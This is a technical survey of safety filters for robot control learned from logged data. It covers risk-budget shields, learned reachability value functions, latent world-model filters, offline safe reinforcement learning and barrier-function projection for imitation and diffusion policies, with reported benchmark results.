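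Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A is harmless and action B has a 10% chance of a violation. The limit is 10% over the whole chain. A shield permits B at the first step, because choosing A from then on would keep the total at 10%. At the second step it ignores the earlier risk and permits B again. A policy that chooses B all four times has a total risk of

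$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$$

With a 20% threshold, as in three of the benchmarks, five such steps could add up to a risk of 67%.

One remedy is to divide the total risk limit by the number of steps. Keeping the risk below 10% over 100 steps would then require a threshold of 0.1% per action. With the warehouse's error allowance, certifying one action at that level would take about 2.4 million collision-free examples using Hoeffding's inequality, or about 4,800 using exact limits.

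Another remedy is a *permissive controller*, which assigns each state a set of permitted actions so that any policy choosing only from these sets meets the overall limit. In the four-step chain, it could permit B at only one step. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) proves that finding the least restrictive sets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) extends the idea to interval models and looks for sets that permit as many actions as possible while meeting the limit for every probability in the intervals.

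A shield can also track the remaining risk. In the 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the state includes a risk budget, and whenever the agent acts, it must assign a budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget. An unsafe state always needs a budget of 100%. In the four-step chain, choosing B first uses 0.1 × 100% = 10%, which is the whole budget, so the agent has to choose A from then on.

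### Why a shield can't be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Shields that forbid all risk can do both, but Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, some environments have no shield that does both.

The proof uses a model with five states. Suppose a robot arrives at crossing 1 or crossing 2 with equal probability. At each crossing it can take a safe route or one that always ends in a collision, and its overall probability of collision must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous route at only one crossing, whichever it is, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always collides.

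When the robot reaches crossing 1 and chooses the dangerous route, the shield can't determine which kind of policy is controlling the robot. Blocking the route interferes with a safe policy. If the shield permits the route, it must block the dangerous route at crossing 2 to guarantee safety, which interferes with the other safe policy. The right decision depends on what the policy would have done at the crossing the robot didn't reach.

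The 2026 method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless permits every safe policy and no unsafe one, where safety is judged by the worst case in an interval-style model learned from samples. The two results are compatible because this shield requires more information from the agent. Before the robot learns which crossing it will reach, the agent must divide the risk budget between the two crossings, for example 100% for crossing 1 and none for crossing 2. The shield then enforces that division.

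An ordinary clone doesn't produce risk budgets, so an engineer would have to add a rule that assigns them. But with a finished policy, unlike one that is still learning, the engineer can find out in advance what it would do at both crossings. If the model is small enough, they can repeat the worst-case calculation using the policy's own action probabilities instead of the safest choice. This gives an upper bound on the policy's total risk, and if that bound is within the overall limit, the policy doesn't need a shield.

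If the policy needs a shield, a log can help decide which risks to permit. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a record of past choices. They permit each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The resulting shield is always safe, though the order of the records affects which choices it permits. The method uses the log only to choose what to permit and assumes the transition probabilities are known.

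In a simulated drone-delivery task with a 20% limit on the risk of a violation, a reward-seeking agent had a 24% risk. A shield that allowed only the safest actions let through 21% of the agent's choices, while the shield built from the log let through 66% and kept the risk at 20%. An older type of shield, which blocks an action only if it is riskier than the safest alternative by more than a set amount, blocked nothing and left the risk at 24%. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, the older type also blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 47.9%.

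## Learning a safety filter from logged data

Counting transitions doesn't work for camera images or continuous readings, because exact states almost never recur. A filter for these inputs has to generalise from logged states to similar ones, so researchers train a neural network to estimate whether the system can still stay safe.

### The safety value function

The calculation starts with a *safety margin* ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise. For the robot driving towards a shelf, the margin could be the number of free cells ahead, or minus the overshoot once it has hit the shelf. The *safety value function* V(s) is the worst margin from s onwards if the system acts as safely as it can:

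$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment.

At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the robot has a margin of 2. But even if it brakes immediately, it crosses both cells in the next step and overshoots by one in the step after, so V is −1. With three free cells, the same braking stops it at the shelf, and V is 0. V is negative in failure states and in states from which failure is unavoidable. Together, these states form the backward reachable tube. Control engineers call this calculation *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*.

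At run time, the filter predicts the state that the base policy's action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold ε, which leaves some room for errors, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a *fallback policy* takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

A cost critic predicts the cost of following one particular policy. V is instead defined under the safest possible behaviour from the next step on, which the fallback policy supplies, so V doesn't depend on the base policy.

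Training a network on this equation requires one change. Any constant lower than every margin also solves the equation, so the network could class every state as doomed and still fit perfectly. Researchers therefore use a discounted version, which has only one solution:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

with γ slightly below 1.

### Latent Safety Filters

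Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. In their main hardware test, a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles and must not spill any. The method has four steps:

1. **Train a world model.** A *world model* compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the *latent*, and predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The log for the bag task contained 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills.
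2. **Train a failure classifier.** The researchers labelled the images that showed a spill. A small network then learned to output a negative number for those latents and a positive one for the rest, which supplies the margin ℓ.
3. **Learn V and the fallback policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm practises inside the world model. It starts from a logged observation, tries actions, and uses the predicted results to improve both networks.
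4. **Attach the filter.** The finished filter checks each action that the base policy proposes, using the switching rule above.

The base policy can be a plain clone, but the filter is trained with reinforcement learning. The robot doesn't move during this training, so nothing gets spilled. But the algorithm searches for actions with a high predicted V, and the world model will get the results of some of them wrong. To limit these errors, Nakamura and colleagues capped each practice run at 25 steps in a simpler car test, because predictions drift further from the logged data as a run continues.

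The car test used a simulated vehicle that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The image-based monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a version that knew the car's exact position. F1 combines how often a "safe" label is correct with the share of safe states the monitor identifies, and a perfect score is 1. The image-based monitor wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where a perfect controller could. The data suited the task unusually well because the log held 2,000 trajectories of random driving in a small arena.

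For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues cloned two base policies from 100 demonstrations each. The strong policy learned from careful grasps around the middle of the bag. The weak one learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed and nothing could fall out. Each combination ran 15 times:

| Base policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filter on |
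|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 | 4 |
| Strong | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 11 spills to 4 is a reduction of 63.6%. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth spilled 24% of the bag. With 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the weak policy's true spill rate with the filter is 8% to 55%. The strong policy's result mainly shows that the filter didn't interfere with it.

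In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. In one failure, the classifier reacted at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. A filter based on estimated risk reduced failures to 22%, but at that setting it left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The test wasn't purely offline, because the world model learned mostly from the base policy's trial runs.

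The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags. Those bags are stiffer, and nothing in the log showed how they move.

### When the world model predicts a safe outcome

Gaps in the log can make a filter too strict or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's log, the filter classed a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, even though the car could still turn right.

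The opposite error, treating unsafe states as safe, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the log has no data on a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the car was simulated driving into that region, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions treats entering the region as a way to reach safety. Because V is computed backwards from later states, the states leading to the region then look safe too.

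UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent. Their predictions tend to differ more where the log has little data. UNISafe treats large differences as failures and calculates V as before, so the fallback policy steers away from unfamiliar transitions as well as known failures.

They tested it on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

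| Filter | Failures | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty filter trained only on successes | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions. Its performance also depends on how much disagreement the filter tolerates. In a car test with no failures in the log, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and 43% with a slightly looser one.

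UNISafe sets the threshold using logged trajectories held out from training, which limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions but not how often it misses dangerous ones. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, where the networks may all make the same error.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that also learns from its prediction errors during use. After each step, it compares the latent that the world model predicted with the one computed from the new observation. It uses the recent errors to build a range of plausible latents and acts on the lowest V in that range. This makes the filter more cautious when recent predictions have been poor, but it can't prevent an accident caused by the first bad prediction.

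### Learning from logged transitions directly

Every logged transition records where one action led, so a method can learn the value function without a world model. This is difficult because the maximum over actions includes actions that nobody took. Suppose the network wrongly rates reversing out of the warehouse crossing as completely safe. Then approaching the crossing at any speed also seems safe, because the robot can supposedly always reverse, and so does every earlier state that leads there.

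*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FISOR, which considers only actions the log supports. FISOR reverses the sign of the safety margin, so higher values mean more danger, and trains two networks. One estimates the hazard of each action in a state, and the other estimates the lowest hazard among the actions logged in that state. A state is feasible if that lowest hazard is zero or less.

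FISOR estimates the lowest hazard with *expectile regression*, which computes an unevenly weighted average. Zheng and colleagues weight values below the estimate nine times as heavily as values above it. This pulls the estimate towards the safest logged actions without evaluating any unlogged ones.

The warehouse log shows the effect. Keswani and colleagues, who use the same hazard estimate, score a safe state as −1 and a violation as 25. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the three actions then have these hazards:

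| Action | Observed collision rate | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 5% | 0.30 |
| Cross slowly | 1% | −0.74 |
| Wait | 0% | −1.00 |

The ordinary average over the log is 0.08, so the crossing would count as infeasible only because the operators usually crossed fast. The lopsided average is −0.44, so the crossing counts as feasible. The policy may then cross slowly or wait, but not cross fast.

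The method is meant to prevent all violations, but in this example it permits a 1% risk. It can prevent them all only if each action always has the same result. When results vary by chance, the scores imply a risk limit, which here is 1/26, or about 3.8%. Matching the operator's 2% limit would require scoring a violation as 49 instead of 25.

In feasible states, FISOR imitates the logged actions that earn the most reward among those it classes as safe. In infeasible states, it imitates the least hazardous logged actions. At run time, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. When Zheng and colleagues removed the training for infeasible states, the policy exceeded its budget on five of six car tasks, in one case by a factor of 6.5.

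Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR met a cost budget of 5 on all 26 DSRL tasks they tested, including the eight from BulletSafetyGym. Chemingui and colleagues found that it met that budget on only six of those eight. It exceeded the budget on the two tasks in which a ball or a drone runs between boundaries, although Zheng and colleagues had reported zero cost for the ball.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's hazard estimate but changes how the policy uses it. FISOR weights each logged action by an exponential function of its estimated advantage, which magnifies estimation errors. FOCAL instead shifts the policy's actions toward better scores from the relevant critic, while keeping them close to the logged ones. It also generates less varied candidate actions near the edge of the feasible region. It discards candidates with a positive hazard and takes the most rewarding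 one left. If none remain, it takes the least hazardous candidate.

FOCAL met the budget on all 26 tasks in their comparison. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, its average reward was 0.54, compared with 0.39 for FISOR. It is also much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking-robot task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. However, the FISOR results in the comparison match those Zheng and colleagues published, so they don't settle the disagreement with Chemingui and colleagues.

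The benchmark measures only average cost, so it is also a weak test of methods that aim for no violations. FOCAL averaged 0.70 of the budget on the driving tasks, or a cost of 3.5 per episode. On one task where a car drives to goals, it averaged 0.65 of the budget, but the reported spread implies that one of the three training runs reached about 1.9 times the budget.

FISOR and FOCAL build the hazard estimate into their own policies. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses logged transitions to train a filter that can be attached to any policy. It also uses expectile regression, but with a single network that scores states. The trained network acts as a *barrier function*, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. The filter changes the base policy's action as little as possible to respect that limit, a form of projection.

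They tested the filter on a cloned policy for a simulated vehicle that has to avoid one fixed obstacle. They counted the episodes without any violation, which is closer to a state-wise test than average cost:

| Policy | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Clone, no filter | 48.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Clone with V-OCBF | 98.3% |
| Clone with V-OCBF and the true equations of motion | 99.5% |
| Clone with a barrier trained through a learned model | 94.6% |

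V-OCBF still needs a model at run time. It learns equations of motion from the log and uses them to work out how each action would change the barrier value. The table suggests that moderate errors in these equations do little harm at run time but more during training. In training, a learned model can again give wrong results for actions outside the log.

Using a single network creates a problem when outcomes depend on chance. FISOR first averages over what followed each action and then looks for the safest action. V-OCBF applies the lopsided average to individual outcomes, so it can't distinguish a safe action from a lucky outcome. Suppose every operator crossed fast and one crossing in 20 ended in a collision. If a safe outcome scores 1 and a collision −1, the same nine-to-one weighting would give the crossing a score of 0.99. Tayal and colleagues recognise that chance can make outcomes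 look too good, and they chose expectile regression over a plain maximum because it depends less on rare lucky outcomes. In this example, though, the lucky outcomes are common.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

A log may contain no failures. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) therefore use only safe demonstrations to train a filter that keeps the system in familiar situations. They first train a policy to imitate the demonstrator. For each logged state, they then draw random actions, keep those that are unlikely under this policy, and use a learned model to predict the state one step after each action. They train a barrier function to be positive on the demonstrations and negative on these predicted states, which serve as stand-ins for failures.

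In a simulated navigation task, the filter reduced the share of time a robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.28%. In a driving task, it reduced the share of time in collision from 81% to 1.56%. Both base policies were deliberately crude, and the driving policy went straight ahead at constant speed. A simpler filter that blocked any action to which the clone assigned a low probability still had collision rates of 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting, and it changed the base policy's actions much more.

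Castañeda and colleagues don't guarantee that the system stays within the familiar region. They also assume that no demonstration contains a state from which failure is unavoidable. A driving log cut off a second before a crash would break this assumption.

Familiar situations are safe only if the demonstrators were careful and their good results didn't depend on luck. Even with the collisions removed, the warehouse log is mostly fast crossings, with very few waits. A filter that favours familiar behaviour would allow fast crossings and might block waiting. In the warehouse without a loading ramp, it would also block reversing, which is harmless there.

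This approach did reasonably well in Tayal and colleagues' vehicle test, where 92.9% of episodes were safe. In the block task, the uncertainty filter that was trained only on successes failed more often than UNISafe, which was also trained on failures.

### How many failures the log needs

The other methods all need some evidence of danger. In the bag experiment, the researchers recorded 150 deliberate spills. For a test of UNISafe on the block-stacking game Jenga, they recorded 90 collapsing towers among 720 trajectories. FISOR and FOCAL assume that the log contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. If the log contains no violations, every state has a hazard of −1 and the filter permits everything. V-OCBF can use near misses to lower its scores, but if every logged margin is positive, nothing in the data would make its barrier negative anywhere.

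Engineers also need failures to calibrate the finished filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the filter's threshold using unsafe transitions held out from training. This limits the filter's chance of accepting a new unsafe action to δ, provided new unsafe transitions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 held-out examples, so a 1% limit requires 99. Holding out all 21 collisions in the warehouse log would allow a limit of 4.5% at best and leave none for training. The same-distribution condition is also hard to meet, because a new policy may fail in different ways from the operators who produced the log.

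A calibrated filter can still be too cautious to be useful. If the latent leaves out whether the robot is carrying a load, a loaded robot that can't stop in time looks the same to the filter as an empty one that can. The filter then has to accept both or reject both. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of including safety labels in the latent. With a separate encoder trained only on those labels, the filter rejected the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals.

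Letting the filter learn during use would supply the missing data. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) trained a safety critic on mixed logged data and attached it to a cloned policy for a simulated robot arm. Collision-free runs rose from 9 to 130 out of 150. The cloned policy stayed fixed, but the critic and its recovery policy kept learning from new runs in the simulator, which isn't possible with only a log.

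## Projecting a policy's actions onto a safe set

Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Whether a cloned policy can still finish its task depends on which states these corrections lead the robot into. In experiments, the share of runs that failed because of the corrections has ranged from none to almost all.

### The nearest safe action

Let a be the action that the policy proposes in state s, and let C(s) be the set of safe actions there. Projection solves a small optimisation problem:

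$$\tilde a^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde a\in C(s)}\ \|\tilde a-a\|^2$$

If a is already safe, the solution is a itself. The hard part is defining C(s) so that it looks ahead.

Control engineers often define it with a *control barrier function* h(s), which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. An action counts as safe if

$$\dot h(s,\tilde a)+\alpha\,h(s)\ \ge\ 0$$

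where ḣ is the rate at which the action changes h, and α is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it. For many robots this condition is linear in the action, and standard software can then solve the problem at every control step.

The condition accounts for future danger only if h does. Suppose a robot is 1 m from an obstacle and can brake at 1 m/s². If an engineer sets h to the distance and α to 2 per second, the condition permits the robot to approach at 2 m/s. The robot would then have to brake at 4 m/s² to stay within the limit as the distance shrinks, which it can't do. It needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

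The engineer can fix this by subtracting the stopping distance:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here d is the distance, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. At 1 m, h is zero at a speed of √2 m/s, about 1.41 m/s. Full braking from there reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the robot always has a safe action left. If the policy outputs 2.0 m/s, the projection returns 1.41 m/s. At 0.5 m, the limit is 1.0 m/s. A reaction delay of 0.1 seconds would lower the limit at 1 m to 1.32 m/s.

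For more complicated surroundings, a filter can simulate the stop instead. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, built such a filter for a four-legged robot with a laser scanner. For each of 120 laser readings, it checks whether the robot would stay clear of the obstacle at 20 moments during a stop. It merges these 2,400 conditions and a few others into a single linear one, cᵀã + e ≥ 0, for which the projection has an exact formula:

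$$\tilde a^{*}=a+c\,\frac{\max\{0,\,-(c^{\top}a+e)\}}{\|c\|^2}$$

The correction is zero if the proposed action satisfies the condition. Otherwise, it moves the action to the nearest point on the boundary. Cinun and Hu apply the formula to an auxiliary signal that drives the speed command. One evaluation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when the software handles all the conditions separately.

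### A safe speed that nobody demonstrated

Suppose some demonstrators drove at 2.0 m/s at this spot and others at 0.5. When a clone proposes 2.0 and the filter returns 1.41, the robot moves at a speed that no demonstrator used there. It then reaches a combination of position and speed that is missing from the log, and the clone must extrapolate to choose its next action. This problem would affect even a perfect clone, unlike ordinary compounding errors, which start with a mistake by the clone. The filter may also intervene again at the next step and push the robot further from the demonstrations.

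A speed of 0.5 m/s would have been safe and familiar, but projection selects 1.41 m/s because it is closer to the proposed 2.0. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses this by comparing each safe trajectory with the policy's whole probability distribution instead of a single proposal. Such a filter should choose 0.5 m/s here, as long as the clone gives little probability to the speeds in between.

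Projection can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. If the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy outputs an action that drives straight toward the goal, the nearest safe action is to stand still. The policy then outputs the same action again, and the robot stays where it is. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists unwanted resting points and endless loops among the side effects of barrier filters, even when the original controller is stable.

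### What online training supplies

An agent that trains online with a filter in place experiences the filter's corrections during training, unlike a policy that has already been trained by imitation. In SAFTER, every action goes through the filter before the simulated robot executes it, and the critic scores the executed action.

Training also uses the filter's derivative, which measures how much the executed action changes when the proposed one does. At 1 m from the obstacle, the robot travels at 1.41 m/s whether the policy proposes 2.0 or 1.9 m/s. The derivative with respect to proposed speed is therefore zero, so training does not lower the proposal. Steering around the obstacle does change the executed action, so training adjusts the steering instead.

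Cinun and Hu compared this with a version that ignored the derivative and treated every change in the proposal as if it reached the robot unaltered. The same filter ran in both versions. They then tested the robots on three unfamiliar maps, each less like the training maps than the last:

| Test map | Success, derivative used | Success, derivative ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-Shift | 98.8% | 89.8% |
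| Medium-Shift | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| High-Shift | 61.4% | 6.2% |

An agent can practise with a filter throughout training and still fail almost everywhere if the learning algorithm ignores what the filter does to its actions. The comparison is only indirect evidence about cloned policies, because SAFTER learns by trial and error. Even with the filter, the better version ended 38.6% of its High-Shift runs in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The safety proof covers a simplified continuous-time model.

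The trained policy relied very little on the filter on the training maps, where it succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. But training a policy to avoid corrections doesn't always help. When Cinun and Hu removed a reward term that discouraged corrections, success rose to 76.2% in High-Shift and fell slightly, to 95.6%, in Low-Shift.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. If the policy has already been cloned, the designer has to adapt the filter to it instead.

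### Slowing down along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter that changes how fast a robot moves but not where it goes. Their path-consistent safety filter, PACS, works with policies that output actions in blocks, such as diffusion policies:

1. PACS converts the block of actions into a series of positions.
2. It computes the fastest smooth movement through those positions that the robot's joints allow.
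3. For each short stretch of the movement, it plans a stop along the same path. It then calculates everywhere that the robot and any moving object nearby could be before the stop is complete.
4. If those regions can't overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that PACS verified, and resumes along the path when it is safe to do so.

PACS supports two safety rules from an industrial standard. *Speed and separation monitoring* requires the robot to be stationary before any contact could happen. *Power and force limiting* permits contact if the robot's energy is too low to cause pain or injury.

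In simulation, Römer and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 200 human demonstrations for each of three standard manipulation tasks, and added a ball that moved around the table. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which the robot completed the task:

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with its filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
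| Barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, speed and separation | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, power and force | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The fairest baseline is PACS with its filter off, because it and all the safe versions translate the policy's output into joint movements. Compared with this baseline, braking changed average success by between −1 and +2 percentage points, while the barrier function reduced it by 66 points. The translation alone reduced success by 21 points, mostly on the Square task. Römer and colleagues attribute that loss to small inaccuracies in converting the positions.

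Planning over whole blocks of actions was also important. A version that braked along the path but handled one action at a time averaged 0.41 and 0.44 under the two rules, 28 points below PACS in each case.

On a real robot arm, the tasks were sorting blocks while a person removed some of them, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth. The measured feeding runs used a printed face. The policies completed 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. The filter raised the share of runs completed without a single violation from 0% to 80%.

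Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever the worst-case movements of the robot and the person could lead to a forbidden contact, so the zero doesn't mean that the unfiltered robot hit someone every time. By that standard, the unfiltered policies were in violation 56% of the time.

In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier function in 43%. With 30 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 14 to 59 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In recorded paths, the barrier function pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, from which the policy often failed to recover.

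The results have several limits. Römer and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tested only one barrier-function method. Their safety proof assumes that sensing errors stay within known bounds and that people and objects can't exceed set speeds and accelerations. They also keep velocity out of the policy's inputs so that slowing down doesn't create an unfamiliar situation. This precaution may be less critical than it sounds, because the simulated policies could have inferred speed from the positions they received for the last two time steps, and braking still did little harm.

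PACS is designed for moving obstacles, which is its most restrictive limit. If someone leaves a pallet across the robot's path, the robot stops and waits until the pallet is gone.

### Obstacles that stay in the way

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) is a filter for static obstacles. While the robot carries out one block of actions, RAIL predicts where it will end up and gets the policy's next plan from there. It checks that the robot's body won't touch anything on the way and that a safe stop could follow. If either check fails, the robot begins the stop that RAIL verified earlier, while the policy keeps proposing new plans. Unlike in PACS, the stop can leave the policy's intended path.

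RAIL eliminated collisions in simulation, but its effect on safe success varied:

| Task and policy | Safe success without RAIL | Safe success with RAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 95% |
| Moving a can, diffusion policy | 58% | 68% |
| Moving a can, ACT | 62% | 58% |

ACT is another imitation method that outputs actions in blocks. The maze results probably overstate RAIL's benefit, because Jung and colleagues deliberately trained the policy on data that included collisions with the walls. The can task is harder, because the arm has to reach through clutter that the unfiltered policies learned to push aside. RAIL lengthened the diffusion policy's runs on this task from 723 steps to 1,385, which suggests that the policy and the filter often counteracted each other.

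Jung and colleagues also tested eight versions of each policy with different settings. The filter improved all eight diffusion policies that replanned every 8 steps, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The ACT policies that replanned every 16 steps lost 7 points on average, and one lost 18. Long blocks of actions can reduce compounding errors, but they may also leave a policy less able to respond when a filter intervenes.

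RAIL has to predict what the policy will observe at the end of each block. That is practical when the observations are positions, but much harder when they are camera images.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closest to replicating the damage that Römer and colleagues found with barrier functions, though the studies aren't fully independent because Römer and one other researcher worked on both. Huang and colleagues tested two large models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In every run an obstacle blocked the direct path, so the robot couldn't complete the task just by braking. The filter fitted simple shapes to the obstacle and the robot's hand, then solved the projection problem with a barrier function.

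Each model trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task, plus 150 more of the kind shown in the table. The figures are shares of 20 runs:

| Extra demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter (task success, with collisions) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, with filter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Varied paths, with filter | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
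| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Every unfiltered run with ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle. The filter prevented all collisions, but π0.5 then completed only one run in 20 on each task. GR00T did much better with the filter, so how much the filter reduces task completion also depends on the policy.

The varied demonstrations used no blocking obstacles and no filter. The demonstrators took paths that were curved or shifted left or right, which covered more of the positions that a filter might later push the arm into. Even with only 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, varied paths gave π0.5 a success rate of 0.50 on the sponge task. A coverage check should therefore consider where the robot will go with its filter attached, because a log that fully covers the unfiltered policy may still lack the positions the filter pushes the robot into.

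The filter was still necessary despite the varied demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs on the sponge task, and in only 50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

### Correcting a plan while the policy generates it

A filter can also act while a diffusion policy is still turning random noise into a plan, which lets the policy adapt the rest of the plan to each correction. *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy for Multi-Stage Robotic Polishing* (2026) explains that if the plan stays far from the safe set until the end, a single projection has to make large changes to the whole sequence, which damages the structure that the policy learned.

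Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply a barrier condition to each denoising step. Let x be one point of the unfinished plan, and let b(x) be positive where the constraint holds. The policy proposes a change to the point, and a small optimisation problem finds the nearest change u for which

$$\nabla b(x)^{\top}u+\alpha\,b(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

This condition has the same form as the earlier barrier condition, but it limits how the plan changes during denoising rather than how the robot moves. A planned point inside an obstacle has to move out, and a point outside can approach the edge only more and more slowly. Xiao and colleagues prove that the finished plan satisfies the constraint at every planned point. Their method requires a known constraint that can be written as a smooth function.

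A point on the path can also get stuck if the noise puts it on the wrong side of an obstacle, because the constraint keeps it from crossing to join the rest of the path. Two variants therefore relax the constraint early in denoising and enforce it fully by the end.

In a maze, all three versions reduced violations to about the size of rounding errors, but the average score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81. The time per denoising step rose from 0.007 to about 0.107 seconds, which increases planning time over 256 steps from about 2 seconds to 27. In a robot-arm task, adding the constraint raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly because it kept the arm's joints from colliding.

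The proof doesn't cover movement between the planned points or a robot that fails to follow its plan. *DiRecT* (2026) compares several existing methods over 100 trials on a simulated task in which an arm has to avoid obstacles:

| Method | Safe | Task completed | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 6% | 96% | 0.2 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 37% | 82% | 18.9 s |
| Projection during denoising | 77% | 97% | 1.4 s |
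| Gradient guidance | 88% | 98% | 6.6 s |

Gradient guidance pushes each denoising step towards lower cost. It does not guarantee safety, yet it was the safest of these four methods. But in *CS-Pi* (2026), where an arm had to place objects on a shelf among new obstacles, it succeeded safely in only 32% of runs, compared with 55% for projecting the finished action.

The CS-Pi method achieved 81%. It projects the finished action, adds noise, and has the policy denoise it again, repeating this until the action is both safe and something the policy would plausibly do. It adds more noise the further the projection moved the action. In the speed example, it would add noise to 1.41 m/s, and the policy would denoise that to a speed near 2.0 or 0.5. The method would accept 0.5 but repeat the process for 2.0.

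Other comparisons suggest that the harm from projecting a finished action depends on the task. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) found that this projection worked better when a robot was moving a can than in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) used a task in which the arm has to avoid an obstacle while staying on the surface of an imaginary sphere, and a correction can easily push it off the surface. Correcting the plan during denoising gave the highest success, ahead of RAIL and projection after denoising.

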